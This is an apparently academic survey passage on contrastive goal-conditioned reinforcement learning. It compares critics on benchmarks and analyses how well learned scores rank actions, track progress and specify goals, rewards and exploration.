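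C-Slerp had the highest success rate on most of twelve simulated tasks. It learned to stack five cubes with a gripper, which none of the other methods ever did. It also built towers of eight cubes in a version where the agent pushes the cubes directly. The standard contrastive method did about as well on short tasks but worse on longer ones.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two methods also used different critics. A better test kept C-Slerp's critic and fixed the number of waypoints. On the eight-cube tower, the agent made little progress with any fixed number, including zero, so adapting the plan seems to matter. When the number wasn't fixed, it fell as the agent neared its goal, and in one maze it rose again after a humanoid reached the goal and fell over.

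Replacing the learned rotation with the identity matrix prevented learning on the tasks tested. The paper attributes this to the score between states becoming symmetric. The identity also gives the same cosine for every number of waypoints K, so C-Slerp would choose K at random, which may have contributed to the failure.

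## How closely trained networks match the theory

An ideal critic ranks actions correctly for the data-collecting policy. A trained network only approximates that critic, and how close it seems to come depends on the test. There are three kinds:

- A goal-retrieval test fixes a state and an action. The critic should give a state that came later in the same trajectory a higher score than an unrelated state.
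- A progress test uses many pairs of states and goals from the recordings. Scores should rise as the number of steps between state and goal falls.
- An action-ordering test fixes a state and a goal. The critic should rank the available actions by their value.

An agent choosing an action depends only on how the critic orders the actions. Retrieval is closest to the training task, but its accuracy doesn't change when an error shifts all of an action's scores equally. In the two-route example with γ = 0.9 and q = 1, the ideal critic scores a true future state above a random one 73% of the time, counting ties as half. An offset of 3 in FAST's scores makes the agent overshoot G but leaves this figure unchanged, because retrieval never compares FAST with SLOW.

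Ranking actions is also harder because scores differ less between actions than between goals. A robot's action usually lasts a fraction of a second. If the agent will stay at the goal once it arrives, an action that wastes one step on the way lowers the ideal score by only 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Scores for goals in different parts of a maze can differ by several units. A critic with errors of about 0.1 could therefore retrieve goals almost perfectly and still rank actions badly.

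### Evidence from 2020 and 2022

The earliest accuracy tests measured predictions about future states. Eysenbach and colleagues compared predicted and true distributions in a gridworld and checked whether C-learning's predicted probabilities for all future states added up to 1. With Monte Carlo training, they did. The total equals the average of exp f over the negatives, so this suggests that the scores contained no large offset c(s, a). Q-learning with hindsight relabelling gave totals below 1, and they were lowest when most of its training goals were random states.

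The same paper used recordings of simulated walking robots to predict the average future state. On a two-legged walker, a conventional model that predicts one step at a time was accurate over short horizons, but its errors built up as γ rose, while C-learning's predictions stayed accurate. Like the retrieval tests, these evaluate predictions for a given action and don't compare actions.

In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues measured how often agents reached their goals, which matters to users but depends on the actor and the collected data as well as the critic. They compared contrastive training with a TD method that used hindsight relabelling, an imitation method and a probability model of future states. With state inputs, only contrastive training solved the hardest task, in which a robot arm moves a block from one bin to another. It also did best on two pushing tasks. The probability model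 did best in an ant maze, where the goal is only a pair of coordinates. With camera images, contrastive training succeeded less than half the time on the bin task and on one of the pushing tasks, but the other methods made no progress on either.

The image-based policies could be brittle. One agent pushed an object to its goal in 78% of trials. Its success rate was 73% when the object changed from black to red, and 0% when the table changed from white to yellow.

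Contrastive training also beat implicit Q-learning (IQL), a TD method, on five of six datasets of fixed recordings from the AntMaze benchmark. On the large maze, its success rate was 48.6% against IQL's 39.6% on the "play" dataset and 54.1% against 47.5% on the "diverse" one. IQL did better on one dataset from the smallest maze, with 87.5% against 79.8%. The comparison favours contrastive training somewhat, because IQL did not relabel goals. An imitation method that did relabel them reached 32.4% and 36.9% on the large maze.

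Eysenbach and colleagues also tested whether the vectors contain information about distance. In a maze of nine rooms, observed as images, they fitted a linear regression from φ(s, a) to the length of the shortest path to the goal. Its test error was lower than with vectors from the relabelling method or an untrained encoder. The information is therefore present, but the regression learns its own weights to extract it, whereas an agent choosing actions has to use the inner product with ψ(g), which may extract it less well.

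### Deeper networks

The 2022 encoders had two hidden layers, and later projects typically used four. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers and counted how many of 1,000 steps each agent spent near its goal. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied that count by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long ant mazes and by more than 50 on humanoid tasks. The humanoid ratios are large partly because the 4-layer agent mostly fell over or threw itself towards the goal.

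Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid learned to walk upright to its goal with a 16-layer network, and in one maze it learned to vault over a wall with a 256-layer one. Greater depth did not help the TD methods in the comparison, and sometimes made them worse.

Maps of the scores suggest that the shallow critics were inaccurate. In one maze, an ant must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions at a short straight-line distance from the goal, even on the wrong side of the wall. The 64-layer critic gave high scores along the open path. Both critics scored each pair by the distance between its two vectors, so the maps are only indirect evidence about inner products.

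Better scores also lead to better data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues separated them by having one agent collect data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when a deep agent collected the data, but both did poorly when a shallow agent collected it. A more accurate network therefore helps only if the data cover the relevant states.

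Depth improves other things besides the critic's accuracy. On one arm task, deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor, but in a large ant maze, deepening the actor helped more. Depth doesn't correct a wrong training target, such as the overestimates Li and colleagues found when falls cut episodes short.

Deeper networks were better at reaching goals further away than any they had trained on. Wang and colleagues trained agents in a U-shaped maze, using only starts and goals at most 3 units apart. The 4-layer agent could reach only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the hardest.

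### Mixed results on fixed datasets

Deeper networks did not help when Wang and colleagues trained on fixed datasets. They tried deeper critics with shallow actors and a different encoder initialisation, but 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate. This is puzzling because the deep learner in their data-sharing experiment also used data another agent had collected. Lawson and colleagues suggest testing whether generated examples would make larger networks useful on fixed datasets.

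The datasets come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test different abilities separately. The maze datasets record a noisy expert travelling between random goals, and the cube and puzzle datasets record a robot arm moving cubes or pressing buttons at random. The table compares contrastive RL with goal-conditioned IQL, a TD method that approximates the value of the best behaviour the data support.

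| Task | Contrastive RL | Goal-conditioned IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83% | 34% |
| Ant, large maze, images | 84% | 4% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 60% | 27% |
| Point, medium maze | 29% | 53% |
| One cube | 19% | 68% |
| 3-by-3 button puzzle | 3% | 95% |

Contrastive RL did much better with walking robots and much worse with the point robot and the robot arm. Judging only by success rates, neither method is more accurate in general.

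Methods with similar average success on a task can differ just as much on individual goals. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* reports that in a large point maze, contrastive RL averaged 33% success and IQL 34%. On one of the five test goals, contrastive RL succeeded 23% of the time and IQL 92%. On another, contrastive RL succeeded 42% of the time and IQL 0%. A plain Monte Carlo value method averaged 4%, so learning from whole recorded futures can't by itself explain contrastive RL's success in this maze.

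Scoring several actions at once has helped on fixed datasets. *Three Steps at a Time* gives the critic a short sequence of up to five actions, which improved performance by an average of 32% across 21 OGBench environments. The gain was still about 30% when the agent replanned after every step, so it doesn't depend on carrying out whole sequences. It may occur because ideal scores differ more between sequences than between single actions. At γ = 0.99, five wasted steps lower the ideal score by 0.05, which is easier to detect than the 0.01 drop from one wasted step.

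### A direct test of action ordering

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) isolates the critic by giving several critics the same state, goal and list of candidate actions. This matches a common use of critics called best-of-K selection, in which a generative model proposes K actions and the agent takes the one the critic scores highest.

Singh compares three main critics. The first is a standard inner product, trained with binary NCE on 1,023 negatives per positive. The second uses the cosine of the two vectors, with a temperature of 0.1. The third is a TD critic, a single network that takes the state, action and goal together and is trained by goal-conditioned IQL. A hybrid that adds a TD loss to the cosine critic fell between the inner-product and cosine critics on most measures of ordering.

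Both contrastive critics were excellent at retrieval. Their AUC, the probability that a true future state scores above a state from another trajectory, was between 0.96 and 1.00 on all eight OGBench tasks that Singh tested. These states came from the training data, so the figures don't measure how well retrieval generalises.

To test how well the scores track progress toward a goal, Singh drew goals up to 60 steps ahead in the recordings and measured Kendall's rank correlation between the score and γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities rank the goals in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship between the rankings. The inner product's correlation was 0.22 to 0.27 on three maze tasks and about −0.02 on a task where an ant dribbles a ball. The cosine critic's correlation was between −0.10 and 0.06, and the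 TD critic's was between 0.49 and 0.79.

To test action ordering, Singh used a generative model trained on the recordings to propose 64 actions for each of 1,500 state-goal pairs. The reference ranking came from the average values of three separately trained TD critics. Singh kept only pairs whose reference values varied clearly more between actions than between critics, which left 688 on PointMaze. The reference was too unreliable to use on AntMaze or HumanoidMaze.

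Singh also ran the critics' chosen actions in the simulator. Each run began with one chosen action, after which the same policy took over regardless of which critic had chosen it. An agent that reached its goal at step T received a return of γ^T. The table shows the PointMaze results.

| PointMaze test | Inner product | Cosine | TD critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unrelated states | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
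| Retrieval, goals from similar starting states | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation with progress | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Rank correlation with reference action order | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Gain in return over a random candidate | 0.007 | about 0 | 0.012 |

The TD critic was the worst at retrieval and the best on every other measure. The inner product's rank correlation of 0.41 means that it ordered about 70% of action pairs the same way as the reference, compared with 95% for the TD critic. Judged by the reference values, the inner product's highest-scoring action recovered about a third of the gap between an average candidate and the best one, while the cosine critic's highest-scoring action was slightly worse than average.

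The differences in return are much smaller. For goals within 60 steps, a gain of 0.012 amounts to arriving one or two steps sooner. The TD critic's return was 0.005 higher than the inner product's, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. On AntMaze, the difference was −0.003, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.022.

### Matched controls

The TD critic differs from the inner product in both training and architecture, so Singh trained all four combinations of the two and measured each one's rank correlation with the PointMaze reference.

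| Training | Inner product | One joint network |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| TD | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Changing the training made more difference than changing the architecture. A contrastive critic with a joint network did only slightly better than one with an inner product, although the joint network was trained with 127 negatives per positive instead of 1,023. TD training raised the inner product's correlation with the reference to 0.70, so an inner product can match the reference much better than it does after contrastive training.

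Another control trained one model both ways, with separate outputs for retrieval and value. When the outputs had separate encoders, retrieval stayed above 0.96 on three mazes, and the value output's correlation with progress ranged from 0.59 to 0.79. Sharing an encoder worked about as well on two mazes, but on HumanoidMaze the correlation with progress fell to 0.16. This control did not test action ordering.

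### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

Singh's most striking result comes from a small artificial problem in which the true values are known. A point moves in two dimensions, and each action is its displacement in one step. An action's value is minus the distance left to the goal afterwards. All recorded actions are at most 0.4 long, and so is the best action for every test goal. The 256 candidate actions are more widely spread, so 71% of them are longer than any recorded action.

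| How the action is chosen | Regret | Choices outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| TD critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Cosine critic | 0.644 | 60% |
| Hybrid critic | 0.856 | 78% |
| Inner product | 0.978 | 94% |

Regret is the difference in value between the best candidate and the chosen one. Choosing by the inner product gave much higher regret than choosing at random. As the number of candidates grew, the contrastive critics chose actions with higher scores but lower true values.

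Errors alone don't cause this. Suppose the candidates' true values and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 4 candidates is then expected to be 0.73 standard deviations better than average, and the highest-scoring of 256 is expected to be 2.0 better. The critic overestimates the chosen action's value by the same amount in each case, but the agent still benefits from the larger pool.

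The choice gets worse when the highest scores belong mainly to bad actions. If 1% of proposed actions are bad but have falsely high scores, a pool of 64 contains at least one 47% of the time, and a pool of 256 does 92% of the time. The chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the share of such actions and K is the pool size. Singh notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar decline in 2023, when they used a learned reward model to pick the best of many outputs.

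The same risk arises with an actor network. To limit it, the offline experiments in "Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning" (2022) rewarded imitation and used the lowest score from several critics. Going from two critics to five raised success on the AntMaze "play" dataset for the large maze from 41.6% to 48.6%. The paper suggests that greater capacity was responsible. Another possible reason is that the lowest of five scores is less likely to be falsely high than the lowest of two.

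### How far the ranking study's conclusions hold

The artificial problem is a poor test of contrastive reinforcement learning. Most candidates lie outside the data, where the theory does not predict the score. More seriously, the positive example for each action is the goal recorded with it, whether or not the agent got there. Half the recorded actions point straight at that goal but have a random length, and the other half are entirely random, so an action's length is unrelated to how far away the goal was.

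Suppose the goal is 0.2 ahead. A step of 0.2 lands on it and a step of 0.4 overshoots, but the training pairs don't teach the critic to score the 0.2 step higher. Given how the data were made, even an optimal contrastive score would not order the candidates correctly, contrary to what Singh states. The score estimates which goal an action was aimed at, while the test measures how close the action gets. The TD critic's task is easier because the reward in this problem is the same distance that the test measures.

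Searching over actions outside the data is still risky. The risk follows from the full-support assumption, and selecting by inner product picked such actions 94% of the time when they made up 71% of the pool. But the regret of 0.978 doesn't indicate how badly a contrastive critic would rank actions in a normal task.

The PointMaze test is fairer because its positives are real future states and its candidates resemble recorded actions. Its weakness is that the reference comes from the same kind of value training as the TD critic, which Singh acknowledges favours the TD critic. It also means that the reference, goal-conditioned IQL, approximates the value of the best behaviour the data support, whereas the contrastive critic averages over all the recorded behaviour. In the two-route example with q = 0.05, the ideal contrastive critic ranks FAST first, but the best possible behaviour starts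 with SLOW. A perfectly trained contrastive critic would then have a rank correlation of −1 with the reference.

The gap between 0.41 and 0.90 therefore comes partly from a difference in targets, and the study gives no way to tell how much. The same problem affects the matched controls, because TD training moves a critic towards the reference's target. The controls do show, however, that the inner-product form explains little of the gap between the contrastive critic and the reference.

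The progress test has a similar flaw, and even an ideal critic could do poorly on it. Between 1 and 60 steps, the logarithm of γ^d changes by only 0.59 when γ = 0.99. The ideal contrastive score also subtracts log p(g), so making a goal 1.8 times as common among the negatives lowers its score as much as moving it 59 steps further away. The test also doesn't predict success very well. The TD critic tracked progress better than the inner product on AntMaze, at 0.60 against 0.27, yet Park and colleagues found that contrastive RL reached more goals than goal-conditioned IQL in all four ant mazes with expert data.

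Singh's poor results for cosine critics don't apply to every method that uses them. Normalising the vectors gave no consistent benefit in the 2022 paper either, but *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* trains its policy on unit-length vectors, and that policy learned to stack cubes. The agent collects its own data, so it can discover when an action's score is falsely high, and it also plans with waypoints.

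The study's main conclusion, that good retrieval is not evidence of good action ordering, holds despite these objections. The two-route example shows why this must be true, and on PointMaze the critic with the worst retrieval chose actions at least as good as those of the other critics.

It remains uncertain whether TD critics choose better actions in practice. The simulator returns are the best evidence because they don't depend on a learned reference. By this measure, the inner product chose better actions than chance on PointMaze, with no clear difference between it and the TD critic. However, each trial changed only one action and the comparison used 102 state-goal pairs, so it could have missed a real difference. Letting each critic choose every action in an episode would be a stronger test. Testing in a small environment where researchers can calculate the data-collecting policy's occupancy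 exactly would also show how much of the disagreement is error and how much comes from the different targets.

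## Using the score to specify a goal

A user gives a contrastive agent a goal, such as a photo of a tidy table or a pair of coordinates, and the agent picks the action whose vector has the highest inner product with the goal's vector. The user writes no reward function, but the goal still defines what the agent should maximise. With an ideal critic, the agent picks the action after which the recorded behaviour spent the most discounted time at the goal.

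This meaning applies only when the agent compares actions for one goal. People also use similarity scores to track progress, choose between goals and detect success, and these uses can require the score to have additional properties.

### Which comparisons are valid

A score contains the log occupancy, the term −log p(g), and any offset the loss leaves. The table shows which of these terms cancel in the difference between two scores.

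| Comparison | −log p(g) | c(s, a) | c(g) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, same state and goal | cancels | stays | cancels | cancels |
| Two states, same goal | cancels | stays | cancels | cancels |
| Two goals, same state and action | stays | cancels | stays | cancels |
| Two goals, different states | stays | stays | stays | cancels |
| One score and a fixed threshold | stays | stays | stays | stays |

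If a critic has no offset that varies with the state or action, its score can therefore both rank actions and track progress toward a goal. In the two-route example with γ = 0.9 and q = 1, the score for G rises by log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 between taking SLOW at the start and heading for G from W. This increase doesn't depend on how common G is among the negatives.

Thresholds are much less reliable. In a finite world an occupancy can't exceed 1, so the highest possible log ratio for a goal is log(1/p(g)). That maximum is 0.69 for G, where p(G) = 0.5, and 3.00 for W, where p(W) = 0.05. A success detector with a threshold of 1 would never report success at G, even if the agent stayed there forever.

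### What the agent is asked to prefer

A user who supplies a goal is asking the agent to be there often, soon and for a long time. Time spent anywhere else is worth zero, so in a finite world, stopping right beside the goal is worth no more than stopping at the far end of the room. A trained network may give nearby states higher scores because of how it generalises.

Side effects also have no value, positive or negative. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room, and the goal specifies only the cup's position. A shortcut saves one step but knocks over a vase. At γ = 0.99, one step of delay lowers the occupancy by 1%. The shortcut therefore has the higher value unless the collision reduces the chance of delivering the cup by more than 1%.

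The goal also doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid learned to vault over a maze wall, which satisfied its goal just as walking around the wall would have. A designer who wanted to test walking would have to exclude vaulting some other way.

Recorded behaviour can supply some of the missing restrictions. For fixed datasets, Eysenbach and colleagues train the actor on a weighted sum:

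(1 − λ) · f(s, a, g) + λ · log π(recorded action | s, g)

The agent only imitates when λ = 1 and only maximises the score when λ = 0. If the demonstrators always walked around the vase, a larger λ makes the robot more likely to do so too. This protection depends on the demonstrators' habits and on the value of λ, which the user of the finished robot may never see.

Specifying tasks this way can be useful because writing a reward is also difficult. An ant rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal may get stuck on the wrong side of a wall. Occupancy takes the wall into account because the recorded ants had to go around it. With this approach, the designer also doesn't have to choose a distance between camera images or balance several reward terms, and one trained agent can accept many goals.

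But the designer still makes choices that affect what the agent prefers, and these are harder to inspect than the terms of a written reward. The discount factor sets how much risk is worth taking to save time, and the recordings determine which later behaviour is built into the score. If the recordings omit falls or something the demonstrator knew, the agent may pursue the right goal by a dangerous route.

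### What the goal input includes

A goal can be a complete state, an image or a few selected features. If it contains only a position, its occupancy is the combined occupancy of all states with that position. The agent then has no reason to prefer one of those states to another.

A complete image can specify more than the task requires. Suppose a photo shows a block at its target and the robot's arm resting on the left. After action A, the block spends 90% of the discounted time at the target, but with the arm on the left for only a tenth of that time. After action B, the block is at the target 20% of the time, always with the arm on the left. The state in the photo has an occupancy of 0.09 after A and 0.20 after B, so the agent picks B. If the goal were only the block's position, it would pick A.

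Some irrelevant details do no harm in theory. Split the goal into a detail n and everything else, x. If the detail is equally likely after every action once x is known, then

d(x, n | s, a) / p(x, n) = d(x | s, a) / p(x)

because the same factor, p(n | x), appears in the numerator and the denominator. A lamp that flickers on and off at random halves both frequencies and leaves the score unchanged. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* reports a related result. Its exploring agent, which uses a contrastive score, performed equally well with and without a screen showing random noise.

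Details that stay constant cause more trouble. If the goal photo shows a white table and the robot is working at a yellow one, no action can lead to the photographed scene. Every ideal score is then minus infinity, so the theory gives no ranking of actions. If all the recordings showed a white table, the scores at a yellow one depend on how the networks generalise, even when the goal photo also shows a yellow table.

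The 2022 pushing agent never succeeded after its table changed colour, which illustrates the practical risk. That test measured the whole policy, so it doesn't show that the goal's vector was wrong. The failure could have come from the actor or from either encoder.

Images can also leave out important information. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a pushing task with a camera that followed the robot's hand, so a wall hid the object at the start of each episode. The agent succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with 75% when the camera was fixed.

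A designer who knows what matters can restrict the goal to it. In one set of experiments, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* gives the goal encoder only the position of a robot's torso or of the cube it should move. But the agent then ignores everything else, including whether the cube is upright or the robot has fallen over.

### Goal encodings that lose the direction

A learned encoding can also discard information the agent needs to act. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on a number line can step left or right. The agent's distance to the goal is enough to compute the value of its current state, but goals one step to the left and one step to the right are the same distance away and require opposite actions. An encoding that keeps only the distance therefore preserves the value exactly but makes good control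 impossible.

Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding Z action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

This means once the state S and the encoding Z are known, the full goal G gives no further information about the best action A. In the number-line example, if the two goals are equally likely, the distance encoding is missing exactly one bit of information, whether to go left or right.

Hyeon and colleagues tested the idea on tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. One policy proposed intermediate goals and another carried them out, using a learned encoding of each goal. On a three-cube dataset, the success rate was 16% with an encoding trained to predict state values, 41% with one trained to predict actions, and 23% with the raw goal. They attribute the raw goal's lower rate compared with the action-trained encoding to irrelevant details, which make intermediate goals harder to predict.

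Contrastive critics are less vulnerable to this problem. The encodings in these experiments depend on both the state and the goal, whereas ψ(g) depends only on the goal and has to give the right score for every action in every state. If two goals have the same ψ, the critic ranks actions the same way for both in every state. An exact critic therefore can't merge the two goals on the number line. A trained critic still could, especially if it learned to distinguish distant goals well but missed the small differences between actions.

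### Several goals and general rewards

A single goal can't express "either shelf is fine" or "get there, but avoid the wet floor". A reward r(g) for each state can. The value of an action is then its occupancies weighted by the rewards, and exponentiated log ratios give this value without requiring an estimate of p(g):

value of (s, a) = Σ r(g) · d(g | s, a) = E over negatives g of [ r(g) · exp f(s, a, g) ]

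In practice, this means drawing a sample of recorded states, multiplying each state's reward by its exponentiated score, and averaging the results. States common among the negatives appear more often in the sample, which cancels the division by p(g) in the score.

Suppose the two-route user gives a reward of 1 at G, −5 at W, where the floor is wet, and 0 at X. For SLOW, the average reward is 0.5 × 1 × 1.8 + 0.05 × (−5) × 2 = 0.4. For FAST, it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, because FAST never visits W. SLOW is therefore better, and remains so as long as the penalty at W is below 8.

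Adding the log scores, weighted by the rewards, gives a different answer. SLOW's total is 0.59 − 5 × 0.69 = −2.9. FAST's score for W is minus infinity, and multiplying it by −5 gives plus infinity, so FAST would win even if the penalty were tiny. A real network's scores are finite, but a very negative score for W would have a similar effect.

A penalty like this can make an agent avoid side effects if the recordings contain them and the goal input shows them, but someone still has to write down the reward. The estimate can also miss rare states. If the wet floor makes up 1 in 1,000 of the negatives, a random sample of 1,000 states will omit it 37% of the time, and the estimate will then contain no penalty for it.

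*Contrastive Value Learning* (Mazoure, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) built an algorithm on this average. They train the critic on recordings without rewards, then use states with known rewards to estimate the value of each action. Their loss is a softmax over goals, so its offset could multiply each action's value by a different factor, and they add the log-sum-exp penalty to limit this. An offset that depends on the goal would be just as harmful here, so a critic trained only with a softmax over state-action pairs is unsuitable.

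Computing an exponential for every sampled state is slow. Mazoure and colleagues avoid it with random Fourier features, a fixed random transformation F for which F(x) · F(y) is approximately exp(x · y) when x and y have length 1. The value is then approximately

F(φ(s, a)) · E over negatives g of [ r(g) · F(ψ(g)) ]

The second factor doesn't depend on the action, so the algorithm can store and reuse it. The whole reward becomes a single vector, as it does for a critic that estimates the ratio directly. Mazoure and colleagues also tried training without the exponential, in the style of the spectral loss, but did not get satisfactory results.

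They compared their method with conservative Q-learning, a standard TD method for fixed datasets. Their method did better overall on a benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks and on seven of nine datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. It also had a higher average return on three of four tasks that used camera images. These results show that a contrastive score can work with general rewards in practice. But the values still describe the policy that collected the data, so the method makes only one step of improvement over the recorded behaviour.

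### Instructions as goals

*PRTS* replaces the goal state with a written instruction and gives later steps of a demonstration more weight. For a deterministic expert, the ideal score for instruction l is

f = (steps remaining) · log γ + C(l)

where C(l) is an offset that depends only on the instruction.

Training treats every demonstration as successful and its last step as the moment of success, so the end of the demonstration defines success, not the instruction. If a demonstrator finished stacking some blocks and then stood idle for 100 steps, the last idle step would count as closest to the goal. With the γ of 0.995 that *PRTS* uses, that step would get 1.65 times the weight of the step that completed the stack.

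*PRTS* tests the score on a recording of a robot putting two shoes in a box, a task outside the training data. With the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 over the recording. With an instruction naming a soy sauce bottle and a paper cup, which were not in the scene, the score stayed between 0.04 and 0.20.

The rise is a comparison between states for one goal, which the theory supports, but the gap between the curves is a comparison between two goals, so the offset C(l) could account for part of it. In theory, the ideal score rises by the same amount at every step, whereas the measured score rose and fell, with its largest jump as the robot closed the box. The curves come from only one recording.

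Contrastive training shapes the internal features of a large vision-language model, and a separate network then learns from demonstrations to produce actions using those features. Because the robot doesn't choose actions by maximising the score, an error in the score can't directly make it select a bad action, as it could if the robot picked the best-scoring of many candidates.

*PRTS* measures the benefit by training the same model with and without the contrastive loss. The table shows success rates after both versions learned from the same standard demonstrations.

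| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, wording and so on | 76.5% | 81.4% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | 20.1% | 31.5% |

The gains were largest where copying a familiar movement would fail, so the features probably help connect instructions to outcomes. But the robot failed more than two-thirds of the time when given a new instruction in a familiar scene.

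### Rewarding exploration

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* uses the score with its sign reversed. The agent has no commanded goal. Its reward for an action is −f(s, a, g), where g is a state that came later in the same trajectory. With an ideal critic, the average reward is

−Σ d(g | s, a) · log [ d(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

This reward is minus the KL divergence between the action's future and the goal marginal. It is highest, at zero, when the action's future matches the average future in the data. The reward equals the entropy of the action's future, which is larger when that future is harder to predict, plus the average of log p(g), which is larger when the future states are common in the data.

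In the two-route example, the average reward is −0.46 for FAST and −0.60 for SLOW. Both futures have the same entropy, since each splits its time 10% to 90% between two positions. SLOW gets a lower reward because it visits W, the rarest position. An ideal critic would therefore discourage the agent from going somewhere rare, which is odd for an exploration method.

The reward therefore favours unpredictable futures among familiar states over novelty alone. Errors in the trained critic also contribute to the reward. If the network has not yet learned to predict what follows an action, the true future gets a low score and the action gets a high reward. The paper argues that these errors matter, and finds that exploration gets worse when a single joint network replaces the two encoders.

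Using the score to specify a goal is more sensitive to offsets than using it to choose actions for one goal. The agent compares the average scores of state-action pairs, so any offset c(s, a) changes its reward. The goal marginal doesn't cancel either, but here it is a deliberate part of the objective. This marginal changes as the agent adds trajectories to its data, so the same action can receive a different reward later in training.

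The method covered more of two simulated mazes than several standard exploration methods. In one maze, the humanoid learned to jump over the wall, which did not happen with any of the other methods. The experiments used distances between vectors as scores, so they are only indirect evidence about inner products.

### Inferring a demonstrator's goal

A user can also specify a goal by demonstrating the task. Wantlin and colleagues train an agent to infer the goal from a single demonstration and then pursue it. Simply choosing the most visited state is unreliable because it may be a corridor that everyone has to pass through. Choosing the highest-scoring goal is also unreliable because it may be a waypoint. After SLOW, for example, W scores higher than G.

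A better inference considers how easy each goal is to reach by accident. Wantlin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator seeks reward but acts somewhat randomly. The probability of a goal g after a demonstration τ is then proportional to

p(g) · exp(R_g(τ)) / Z_g

Here p(g) is the goal's probability before the demonstration, R_g(τ) is the reward the demonstration would earn for goal g, and Z_g is large for goals that almost any behaviour would satisfy. Suppose a demonstration earns 6 if the goal is to be in the corridor and 4 if it is to be in a distant room. If log Z_g is 5 for the corridor and 1 for the room, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the room is now e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the corridor.

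Because Z_g is hard to calculate, the method trains a separate network to infer goals. The agent pursues goals it has chosen itself, and the network learns to predict each goal from the states and actions that follow. Given a demonstration, the network predicts the goal from each step, and the method multiplies the resulting probabilities. This works if the demonstrator behaves much as the agent would when pursuing the same goal.

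The contrastive critic serves only to train the policy that pursues the inferred goal. The scale of its score still matters, because the actor's objective adds exp f to a reward for random behaviour, and exp f is the value divided by p(g). The value of a goal with p(g) = 0.05 therefore counts ten times as much, relative to the reward for randomness, as that of a goal with p(g) = 0.5. The theory behind the inference does not include this factor of 1/p(g).

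In simulated tasks where the robot could stay at its goal, the agent also imitated well when it used the last state of the demonstration as its goal. This wouldn't work for tossing a ball to a certain height, because the ball has come down by the end.

Wantlin and colleagues also ran tests with demonstrations of an ant-like robot running, jumping and flipping, movements that have no natural final state. They added the speed and rotation of the robot's torso to the goal, so that "run forward" meant reaching a fast-moving state. The agent imitated these movements better than two earlier methods that infer a general reward, but someone had to know that speed and rotation were the features to add.
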